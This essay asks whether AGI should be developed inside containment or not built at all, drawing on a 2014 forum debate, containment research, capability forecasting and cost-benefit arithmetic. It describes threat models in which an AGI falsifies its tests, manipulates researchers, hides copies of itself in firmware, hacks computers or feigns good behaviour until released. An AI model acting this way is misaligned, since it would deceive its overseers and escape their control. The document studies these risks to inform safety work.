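# Containing or Preventing Artificial General Intelligence: Is Controlled Development Justified if Uncontrolled Emergence Is Unlikely?

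## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most or all intellectual tasks. Many researchers think such a system could do enormous harm if its aims differed from ours, but they disagree about what to do. Some would build and study AGI inside containment, meaning barriers that keep it from acting on the world without authorisation. Others think the barriers would not help, or that nobody should build AGI at all. The disagreement is hardest to settle if AGI is unlikely to appear by accident or in secret, because then not building it looks like a real option.

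Much of the worry is about what might follow AGI. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any person in nearly every field. *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) explains that an AI system with enough ability could help people develop better AI, and that beyond some point this help could speed up progress far past its present rate. An intelligence explosion is a series of such improvements, each making the next easier, that quickly leads to superintelligence.

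*How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely*, posted in early 2014 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, argues for building AGI in containment. It opens in an imagined 2040, when American and European research agencies announce a three-year programme to create a superhuman intelligence. The essay argues that someone working in a basement is unlikely to stumble on AGI, which will probably come from a large, well-funded effort like the Manhattan Project. Political pressure may push that effort ahead before anybody knows how to guarantee that the system's aims are safe. But prototypes are usually slow and fragile, so the first AGIs will probably be too weak to set off an intelligence explosion, and strict containment could hold them for some years. Researchers could use those years to set traps for malevolent behaviour, monitor how the systems reason and test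 ways of constraining them. What they learned would help to make stronger systems safe.

The essayist predicted that the first AGI will be "a Chicago Pile, not a Trinity". Chicago Pile-1, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942, was arguably the first nuclear reactor, and Trinity was the first test of an atomic bomb. Opponents of building AGI use the same reactor as a warning. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the team cut some safety corners by modern standards, most obviously by building the pile under the stands of a university rackets court in a major city. A weak first prototype is reassuring only if the people running it are careful, and Chicago Pile-1 is mixed evidence that they will be.

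Readers of the essay mostly disputed the claim that early systems would stay weak. One commenter thought that the only practical route to human-level AI might be a program that starts below human ability and rewrites itself, and that such a program could become superhuman before anyone could stop it. Another asked how a program could design something more intelligent than itself if it was less intelligent than its own designers. The reply was that evolution had produced people despite being much less intelligent than they are. Defenders of the essay suggested limiting which parts of itself a program could change, and freezing it at intervals for inspection. Critics answered that frequent freezing would make the project impossibly slow, while infrequent freezing would miss the moment when the system became dangerous. Nobody in the exchange could cite a working AGI as evidence, and one participant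 called their own position an intuition.

Commenters also disagreed about whether a superhuman system would stay contained. One argued that people cannot imagine everything such a system might try, and so cannot rule out that some of it would work. The system might also behave well only because it had worked out that people were testing it. The stock example is a system that pursues the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips without limit. It might act as a friend of humanity until people released it, and then start making paperclips. Defenders of containment replied that this scenario assumes intelligence that early systems would lack. They added that a project could refuse to release any version it had experimented on, and consider releasing only a substantially changed successor.

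Another objection was that competition with rivals would leave armies and companies no time for safety precautions. Others replied that the United States put a fairly high emphasis on safety during the Space Race, even though it was in a hurry.

These exchanges reflected a disagreement about how people learn to make a new technology safe. One supporter of experiments compared AI-risk theorists to people in the eighteenth century planning air traffic safety without knowing about engines or radar. An opponent replied that humanity can survive a car crash but might not survive an AGI failure, and noted that physicists had used theory to rule out, before any test, that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The supporter agreed but said the physicists already had working designs and results from smaller experiments. The main question is whether experiments on weak systems teach enough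 about strong ones before the strong ones exist.

In 2014 the question concerned a machine that seemed far off. The essayist called AGI "really a political non-issue". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), a group that studies AI risk, wrote that a natural response to proposals for early safety work was that AGI appeared to be decades away, but argued for starting anyway. *Will AGI surprise the world?*, another LessWrong post from that year, likened elite awareness of the problem to elite awareness of global warming in the early 1980s. There were some signs of corporate interest. Google bought researcher Shane Legg's AGI startup that January, and a forum user announced the news under the title *Google may be trying to take over the world*. Today several companies openly pursue AGI, although the essayist had thought it unlikely to emerge even from a top corporate laboratory.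 Protesters have marched against it, campaigners want governments to ban it, and in September 2026 the governor of California signed an order to explore new AI rules, including a possible "kill switch". The practical decision now is what to do about projects already under way.

### AGI, containment, alignment and prevention

Researchers still disagree about what counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental skills and its proficiency at each. The paper tests systems with the batteries that psychologists use on people and scores them from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, credits this one with naming its reference group precisely. The systems scored in 2025 fell short because they were highly proficient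 in knowledge but seriously weak elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories. Newer systems are considerably stronger, so those results are a poor guide to how far off AGI is now.

The same comparison shows that the definition leaves open whether AGI must act on its own or only perform well when prompted, which matters for containment. A program that only answers questions needs little contact with the outside world, so its operators can isolate it without losing much of its value. Isolation would make a program that books flights, writes to people and runs other software much less useful. The broad definition of AGI given above covers both kinds of system.

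James Babcock, Janos Kramar and Roman Yampolskiy describe the engineering problem in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). Prudent developers will want to test an AGI before they use it, but testing a system of human-level intelligence or above may itself be unsafe. They therefore need a container in which people can run tests safely and reliably. A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), lists what the container has to prevent. An unsafe AGI would probably have reason to falsify its tests, manipulate the researchers, gain access to more resources, plant dormant copies of itself in the built-in software of devices, and hack computers on the internet. The researchers use "containment" to mean the barriers that stop it from doing these things. This covers much more than disconnecting the system from the internet, since an offline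 system could still corrupt the test results its developers rely on.

Alignment means giving a system acceptable aims, whereas containment limits what a system can do whatever its aims are, up to some level of capability. Babcock and colleagues mention two approaches to alignment. Value learning means programming an AGI to learn what people value and to further it, and corrigibility means programming it to help its makers find and fix its faults, or at least not to resist them. They write that an AGI with both properties would not need containment, but that experience with software suggests developers are very unlikely to get this right at the first attempt. They therefore see containment as a tool for developing and testing aligned systems, not as a long-term solution.

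Prevention means not building AGI, and stopping others from building it, either temporarily or permanently. One form is a capability ceiling, a rule that allows AI development up to a stated level of ability and forbids it beyond that. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes the temporary version as averting machines that might destroy humanity, "at least while the degree of their apocalyptic tendencies is ambiguous". The essay also records that people worried about extinction from AI had historically dismissed or ignored slowing it down. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) did include this option in its survey of proposals, which it sorts into measures that society could take, external constraints on an AGI's behaviour, and designs that make an AGI safe from within. Prevention belongs in the first group, containment in the second, and alignment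 in the third. A government or company can combine them, for instance by forbidding AGI for ten years and requiring containment after that.

The remaining terms concern how AGI might come about. Uncontrolled emergence is AGI coming into existence outside effective containment, whether through an accident, an unauthorised project or a careless authorised one. Accidental emergence covers only cases in which nobody intended to create AGI, or nobody noticed that they had. A rogue developer is a person or group that builds AGI in defiance of law or agreement, without state backing. A state programme is an AGI project that a government runs, funds or directs, openly or in secret. These need separate names because evidence about one may not apply to another. For example, it may be very hard to create AGI by mistake but quite easy for a government to hide a laboratory.

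### The conditional claim and the building claim

People who favour containment may be making either of two claims. The conditional claim is that if anyone builds AGI, they should build it in containment. Someone can hold this view without recommending that anyone build AGI, just as they can advise people to keep any fireworks at home in a locked metal box without advising them to buy fireworks.

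The building claim is that people should build AGI, provided that they build it in containment. Anyone who makes this claim needs a reason to think that building contained AGI is better than building none. Containment is meant to make AGI safer, but that is not a reason to build it. Similarly, a doctor who recommends an operation on the condition that an anaesthetist is present still needs a reason to think the patient will do better with the operation than without it.

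The two claims rest on different comparisons. To defend the conditional claim, one has to show that contained development, which means deliberately building AGI inside containment, is better than building AGI without containment. The building claimLequires showing that contained development is better than not building AGI. Someone who ranks not building first, building in containment second, and building without containment last can consistently accept the conditional claim and reject the building claim.

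The 2014 essay supports the two claims with different reasons. When a commenter complained that its scenario was too specific, the reply was that readers needed to accept only one of two premises: that some organisation will attempt AGI before anyone can guarantee its safety, or that redundant safety measures are good practice. Either premise is a fair reason for the conditional claim, but it doesn't show that anyone should start an AGI project. The essay's case for starting one has to depend on experiments producing knowledge that is worth the danger of getting it.

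The likelihood of uncontrolled emergence matters mainly to the building claim, since the conditional claim holds either way. If somebody else would probably create AGI outside containment anyway, a careful project that holds back may only let a careless one build it instead. If nobody else is likely to create it, holding back probably means AGI won't be built, and by going ahead, the careful project would itself become the main source of danger.

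### What "containment is pointless" can mean

Some critics mean that containment is unnecessary because there is no danger to contain. In the 2014 comments, one called the intelligence explosion a "movie plot threat", the security writer Bruce Schneier's phrase for vivid, over-specific dangers that draw effort away from general safety. Another thought the probability of a hostile AI too low, and the evidence for it too "brittle", to justify spending on it. If they are right, barriers waste money and make AI less useful without making anyone safer. Their opponent agreed that without the risk "the safety protocols are pointless", but argued that low confidence about how an AGI would behave calls for stronger precautions. That seems the better inference when the possible loss is very large, though it does not determine how much to spend.

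Other critics accept that the danger is real but say that containment cannot hold. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has written that "intelligence is inherently impossible to control". The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that over some years of the captive's own time, the captive would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Babcock and colleagues accept that containment will not work in the long run, but still want it for testing. The disagreement is therefore about how long containment has to last, and how capable a system it has to hold.

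Containment could also make matters worse. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, assumes that AI threatens humanity's existence and concludes that, under certain further assumptions, safety measures are "not merely pointless or useless, but actively dangerous". For example, a barrier might hold long enough for developers to build a more powerful system, and then fail. It might also encourage risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure makes the activity seem safer. Even if good barriers make each laboratory safer, they may increase the danger to everybody else by persuading more companies to build AGI, for instance ten instead of two.

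Finally, containment may be pointless because others will build AGI without it. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal (2020) considers a future in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. She thinks this is particularly likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build. One laboratory's barriers, however good, would not restrain these people. Supporters of the building claim often conclude that a careful project should build AGI first, while opponents often conclude that the effort should go into stopping careless projects.

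## Whether AGI could arrive by accident

People who warn that AGI could arrive by accident mean several different events. These differ in whether anyone intended to build AGI, whether the project had permission, and whether the AGI stayed contained.

| Case | Did anyone intend to build AGI? | Did the project have permission? | Did containment hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained development | Yes | Yes | Yes |
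| Careless project | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rogue developer | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Accidental emergence | No, or nobody noticed | Usually, but for something weaker | Only if barriers meant for something weaker were enough |
| Unintended release | Yes | Yes | At first |

A state programme has its own government's permission but may break a treaty, so it could resemble either a careless project or a rogue one.

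Accidental emergence differs from accidental release, in which people build AGI on purpose and then lose control of it, perhaps because it escapes or somebody copies it. Similarly, when a known virus leaks from a laboratory, the laboratory has accidentally released something it grew on purpose. AI systems have already left their test environments, but those incidents are weak evidence about whether a developer could create AGI without meaning to.

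### The case against accidents, and the replies

A scientist can stumble on an effect that already exists in nature, but a machine needs many parts that work together. *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely* grants that lucky accidents sometimes happen in science, but calls them "remarkably rare in engineering" and asks readers for counterexamples. It adds that people usually don't develop a technology without a clear idea of what it will look like, so it expects AGI to come only from a large, funded plan.

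One commenter supported the essay's other claim, that the first AGI would be weak, with a story about alien bees that are intelligent only as a hive. The hive builds a single artificial bee, which is much less intelligent than the hive and so can't suddenly outpace it. Likewise, an AI that matched one person would fall far short of the combined work of everyone who contributed to it, which the commenter put at millions of years of human labour.

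Another commenter expected AGI to arrive without a big project. The commenter argued that most problems that seem to need human-level intelligence probably don't, so specialised programs will manage companies, do research and write software long before AGI exists. AGI will then be "just a small final step", which anyone could take because it requires ideas rather than resources. Sotala and Yampolskiy give a commercial reason to expect such a step. They expect the incentive to build a general system to grow as automation spreads, because specialised systems often need major changes for each new task, and the jobs left over will be the ones that need adaptability.

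A third reply was that large, well-funded efforts also make fatal mistakes, as the Challenger space shuttle and the Chernobyl power plant showed. In both cases, a big project lost control of something it had built deliberately, so the disasters are evidence about careless operation and unintended release rather than about whether AGI could be built by accident. The small-final-step argument is a better reply because, if it is right, AGI would not need a big plan of its own.

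### What developers plan and what they get

Modern AI supports part of each argument. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text from a huge collection. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results such as correct solutions and working code. Nobody specifies most of the model's abilities in advance. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the field's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process".

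The essayist was right that the most capable systems would come from large, funded plans. But the argument from engineering depends on builders knowing roughly what their machine will do. AI developers set out to build a model without knowing exactly which abilities it will have, so they could create something more general than they intended.

The claim that anyone could take the last step depends on cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, collects three estimates, which imply that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halves every six to eight months. At those rates, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost between $4 million and $16 million in four years, even if hardware got no cheaper. Magic, an AI company, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it has already matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro,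 a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computing, for about $500,000.

Cheap training would matter most after somebody had built AGI. A small group that then copied the method would be building AGI deliberately, which makes it a possible rogue developer. A small group could create AGI by accident only if the methods became cheap and public before anyone recognised what they could produce.

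### How well developers can forecast abilities

Developers use the results of small training runs to forecast those of large ones. They forecast pretraining loss best. This loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −log *p* over all predicted tokens (words or pieces of words), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss would be log 4, or about 1.39.

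A scaling law is a curve fitted to the results of small training runs and extended to larger ones. These curves predict loss well. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes a team that published a forecast of 2.252 before a large run and achieved a lower final loss. However, loss is useful as a warning only if it shows what a model will be able to do.

For some skills, developers can forecast test scores too. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fits the formula −log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α, where *Q* is accuracy, *C* is training compute, and *A* and α are constants for each test. If ten times the compute halves −log *Q*, accuracy rises from 25% to 50%, then to about 71% with another tenfold increase. On twelve standard tests, the formula predicted the scores of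 models with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The error was 5.6 points on a set of school mathematics problems. But the researchers fitted their curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above guessing, so the method needs smaller models that already have some of the skill.

Other studies found less regularity. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale or jumped. The same task could also follow a clean trend in one team's experiments and an irregular one in another's. More flexible forecasting methods help. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used a neural network to make the forecasts, which cut the average error on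 66 tasks from 3.56% to 1.99%.

Forecasting is hardest when small models can't do a task at all, because their scores are all zero and show no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) addressed this by giving models part of a worked solution. Even weak models then scored above zero, so the researchers could work out how scores depended on model size and the amount of help, and use that relationship to predict what a larger model would score with no help. Across several model families and difficult tests, this cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one series, a forecast based on small models came within 3 points of the score of a model with a thousand times more compute, whereas an ordinary curve missed by 13.

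This is a considerable improvement, but the method needs a test and, usually, worked solutions, so nobody can use it to forecast a skill they haven't thought to test.

Training after pretraining adds more uncertainty. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning. That omission can be large. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with little difference in pretraining. He concludes that almost all the company's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A forecast based only on loss would have missed that progress.

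OpenAI has since matched its past loss figures with the abilities that appeared at each level. Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese site DoNews that fluent conversation appeared at a loss of about 0.99 and effective step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91. Major abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics appeared below 0.8. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and nobody has tests for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Developers compiled the list afterwards by testing and using finished models.

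Researchers have disputed how unpredictable models' abilities are since at least 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger models have and smaller ones lack. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) argued that these abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all of them are right. A model that gets each digit right 70% of the time gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 90% per digit the figure is 35%, and at 97% it is 74%, so steady improvement looks like a leap. Wei responded, according to the magazine Nautilus, that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) later found that models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their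 loss fell below a threshold.

The risk of an accident depends less on the explanation for new abilities than on whether developers can predict them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, point out that the general claim of new abilities emerging as error falls does not specify which abilities will emerge or when. Newer forecasting methods can do so for some known skills, but no comparable method exists for general intelligence as a whole.

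### A training run that overshoots its forecast

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a recent example of a model that exceeded the trend in cybersecurity skills. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen tests of these skills into an index and found that the model was around seven months ahead of trend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested it and called it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for cybersecurity, and the skills came with general gains in coding and reasoning.

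The overshoot did not extend to every skill. Anthropic tested a later model, Mythos 5, on automated AI research and found it on the expected trendline and well below the company's human engineers. AGI requires broad ability, so a leap in one skill would not normally produce it. The danger is greater once a system matches people at nearly everything and has only one or two weaknesses left, because an unexpected gain in those areas could produce AGI in a training run that its developers expected to fall short.

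Faster progress also makes timing errors more serious. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Being seven months ahead of trend would have meant a loss about 0.013 lower at the old rate, but would mean one about 0.09 lower at the new rate, slightly more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The comparison is rough because equal falls in loss do not necessarily bring equal gains in ability. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss may account for the apparent acceleration.

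A developer who wants to stay below a capability ceiling therefore has to leave a margin for error. The margin can be fairly small if forecasts are typically wrong by 4 points on the relevant test, but it has to be much larger if they are wrong by 21. Nobody can calculate the margin for an ability that has no test.

### AI systems that help to design their successors

In the 2014 discussion, the self-improving machine was a single program rewriting itself, whereas the current version is a company whose researchers use AI to build better AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied this at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI assistance. Estimates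 of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

Doubling the overall pace probably takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. She assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of labour when computing stays fixed. Two to three times the output would therefore take four to nine times the labour. Because ideas also get harder to find, she puts the present gain in researchers' productivity at very roughly ten times.

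Other evidence also suggests a substantial gain, though not necessarily one that large. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

The speedup surprised professional forecasters of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the result "very unexpected". They now think that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably become good enough in 2027 that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human team without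 AI.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI does in practice. He finds that a popular extrapolation of the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability gives figures 33 times higher than OpenAI's internal data and 41 times higher than Google's. AI could still speed up research greatly, since an assistant can save researchers a lot of time without being able to run a long project alone. But the gap suggests that people still direct most of the work, and so have a chance to notice where it is leading.

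AI-designed successors make an accident more likely mainly because they could make forecasts less reliable. Developers forecast from scaling laws, which describe models built in similar ways. If an AI system finds a much better training method, developers have to repeat their small experiments before they can forecast the next large run, and competition gives them a reason to skip this step. Pachocki reports that AI already contributes ideas for pretraining, and thinks a cascade of fundamental breakthroughs could begin as early as 2027. A company that automated its research on purpose might still produce a system it did not intend or expect.

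### A company that passes the threshold without agreeing that it has

AGI could also arrive by accident if nobody recognised it. A company that constantly tests its models is unlikely to miss it entirely, but disagreement about what the tests mean is much more plausible. A dispute at Anthropic shows how such disagreement could arise even over a threshold considerably more precise than AGI.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It is met if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's findings, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had apparently already met it. The measurements were inconclusive because plausible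 estimates of the speedup fell both above and below a factor of two.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk. METR then assessed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

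Outsiders would find it hard to correct a company that made this mistake about AGI. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Companies also use their strongest models before the public sees them. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased model. Tests are also becoming less useful as a warning because the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

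AGI has no agreed definition, and a company that announced it had built AGI might face new restrictions or lose customers. The company could therefore keep calling a system a strong assistant, and keep using containment suited to an assistant, after other people would have called it AGI.

### Which accidents remain plausible

The first AGI is very unlikely to come from someone who was not trying to build highly capable AI. The plausible accidents would happen at companies already working close to AGI. A model could turn out more general than its developers forecast, AI-led research could produce a successor that nobody planned, or managers could fail to accept that they had built AGI. Later, if the methods became cheap and public, smaller groups might also create AGI without aiming for it.

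This gives the building claim little support. A project to build AGI in containment would risk these accidents itself, and could prevent them elsewhere only if it led other companies to stop or work more safely. Halting development well short of AGI would prevent most of these accidents if the halt applied to every company near the threshold and left enough margin for forecasting errors.

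## The argument that containment is worthwhile however AGI arises

An accident is only one of the ways in which somebody could end up running an AGI. Supporters of containment argue that barriers are worth having in all of them, so nobody needs to settle first how AGI will arise or how likely it is. *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely* supplies most of the argument, which has four premises:

1. Someone may build AGI before anyone can prove that it is safe.
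2. The first AGI systems will be weak enough for barriers to hold them.
3. Experiments on those systems will teach researchers things that theory alone cannot.
4. Extra safeguards are good practice, even for a project that already has some.

The conclusion is that anyone who builds AGI should build it in containment. Barriers would add little if every developer waited for a proof of safety, and they would fail if even the first systems were strong enough to escape. The experiments also offer a benefit beyond avoiding disaster. Extra safeguards matter because a project may be wrong to trust its existing precautions. One defender of the essay pointed out that cars have seat belts and airbags even though safety is already built into their structure.

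### The first reactor and the first bomb

According to the essay, an AI system needs three things to set off an intelligence explosion: the ability to change its own code, the time, data and hardware to do so, and enough intelligence to choose changes that help it make further changes. Researchers can directly restrict the first two. They could approve all incoming data, let the system respond only to tests they had written in advance, and install a failsafe that freezes it if its code changes too much too fast.

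Intelligence is harder to restrict, so here the essay relies on its claim that prototypes usually perform poorly. It compares the first AGI with Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, rather than Trinity, the first atomic bomb test. Reactors and atomic bombs both run on a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, and after *n* generations its size is *k*ⁿ times what it was. When *k* is 1.001, a hundred generations make the reaction about 10% larger. When *k* is 2, they make it about 10³⁰ times larger. People can slow the first reaction but have no chance of stopping the second. The essay predicts that the first AGI will be a breakthrough its makers can manage in the same way, because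 each improvement it made to itself would lead to little further improvement.

A commenter added that a reactor can't explode like a bomb mainly because it lacks parts that a bomb needs, such as the assembly that compresses the fuel. Leaving abilities out of an AI might likewise make it safer than adding rules would. A reply applied the same idea to procedure, arguing that releasing the system or giving it more hardware becomes much harder if the project's protocol contains no option to do so.

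The same commenter expected any explosion to start early and slowly. Some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, so when people bring pieces of plutonium together, the reaction reaches considerable power before *k* passes 1. Similarly, human researchers and their software already improve AI, so adding AI systems should have a noticeable effect well before those systems can do the work alone. The speedup that METR measured at Anthropic fits this prediction.

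The comparison is weaker as evidence that AGI will be manageable. Fermi's team could count neutrons as they added layers to the pile to tell how close *k* was to 1. AI developers have no such gauge for general intelligence. The reactor stage was also short. The Trinity test came less than three years after Chicago Pile-1, and it used plutonium from larger reactors that built on lessons from the pile.

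### What experiments would teach

That history matters to the premise about experiments, because research on weak systems can also help people build strong ones. The essay accepts this, and expects researchers to learn how to cause an intelligence explosion, as well as how to make AI safe, in the period before one happens.

Supporters want experiments anyway because they distrust theory on its own. One wrote that designs engineers call provably safe usually aren't, because the theoretical model always leaves out some aspect of the physical system. Different kinds of AI may also need different barriers. The essay suggests that a simulated human brain would be hard to understand but could do little to improve itself without more hardware. Researchers could study how self-modification damages the constraints they have imposed, and whether they can add new constraints to an existing system.

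An opponent replied that researchers need enough theory before each experiment to show that the experiment is safe. The two positions are compatible if researchers alternate between theory and experiment, keeping each new system similar enough to the last for earlier results to apply. This works less well if abilities improve in large, unexpected jumps.

### Tools that take years to mature

Babcock and colleagues also argue that nobody knows when developers will need strong containment, and that experts have badly misjudged new technologies before. Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, began operating.

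Security software matures slowly because its makers can't find all their own mistakes, so independent experts have to attack it, often repeatedly, before others can trust it. The three researchers searched a public database of known flaws for the main products that isolate one program from the rest of a computer, and found that every product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. Some improvements might also require changes to the next generation of other software, which would take longer still. The researchers conclude that starting work on containment once AGI looks imminent would be too late.

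These flaws are also a good reason to use several barriers. If three barriers of the same type each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all three fail 1 time in 1,000. But if there is also a 1 in 50 chance of a shared flaw that defeats every barrier of that type, the risk of escape is at least 1 in 50, however many of them the project adds. Babcock and colleagues therefore recommend combining dissimilar barriers with alarms that detect a break-in.

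Sotala and Yampolskiy consider a team that creates AGI unexpectedly. The team might have invested little in security, but its system might be limited enough for simple barriers to contain it. They suggest developing off-the-shelf containment software that is cheap and easy to install, so that such teams would be more likely to use it. These teams would benefit most, because projects with large security staffs already have defences.

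Containment software helps only if it is running when the system becomes dangerous. A team that hasn't noticed what it has built won't know to install it, so developers would have to run it by default. Convenience is therefore important. Babcock and colleagues worry that researchers will break something essential to security to work around an awkward container. Their guidelines distinguish light, medium and heavy containment, which give up progressively more convenience for security, and a team that expects nothing unusual will probably accept only the light kind. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that barriers are much less reliable when designers did not plan for them, and that a team with elementary barriers may wrongly feel it has done its duty.

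Ready-made containment software matters less for the first AGI than it seemed to in 2014, because an unexpected AGI would now most likely come from a leading company, which already has security staff. It could matter more later if small groups began to copy published methods. Even a rogue developer has a reason to keep control of their own system and might use free tools to do it, but nobody could force them to.

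### How large a risk justifies the cost

Barriers cost money, slow research and make a system less useful, so they can't be worthwhile at every level of risk. A simple test is that containment pays if

cost < (fall in the probability of disaster) × (loss if disaster happens).

Suppose that containment costs $100 million, a disaster would cost $10 trillion, and containment lowers the probability of disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. That reduction of 1 in 20,000 gives an expected saving of $500 million, five times the cost. If the probability fell by only one in a billion, the expected saving would be $10,000. Containment breaks even if it lowers the probability by 1 in 100,000, which is its cost divided by the loss from a disaster.

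The fall depends on how likely disaster is without containment and on how much of that risk containment removes. This table gives the expected saving when the loss is $10 trillion:

| Risk without containment | Containment removes 50% | Containment removes 10% | Containment removes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $50 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500 million | $100 million | $10 million |
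| 1 in 1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 1 in 500 million | $10,000 | $2,000 | $200 |

If the risk is 1 in 100, containment that costs $100 million and removes only 1% of that risk saves ten times its cost. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, containment has to remove more than a tenth of it to be worthwhile. If the risk is 1 in a million, even perfect containment would save only $10 million.

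A larger potential loss makes containment worthwhile at lower probabilities. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, mentions estimates that quadrillions of dollars are at stake in advanced AI. If a disaster cost $1 quadrillion, the break-even point would drop to 1 in 10 million.

Projects can also apply the test to each layer of containment separately. Suppose light containment costs $1 million and removes 30% of the risk, and heavy containment costs another $99 million and removes another 20%. With a loss of $10 trillion, light containment is worthwhile if the risk is above about 1 in 3 million, and adding heavy containment is worthwhile if the risk is above about 1 in 20,000. Cheap containment is therefore much easier to justify to people who think AGI is unlikely. Sotala and Yampolskiy's off-the-shelf software would be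 even easier to justify, because many projects could share the cost of developing it.

Containment can pass this test and still be a poor use of money if something else would reduce the risk more cheaply. If barriers made developers more reckless, the probability of disaster could rise, and containment would then fail the test however little it cost.

### Why the argument does not reach the building claim

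Whether containment is worthwhile depends on how a contained AGI project compares with the same project run without barriers. That comparison can't show that AGI should be built, because it leaves out the option of having no project at all.

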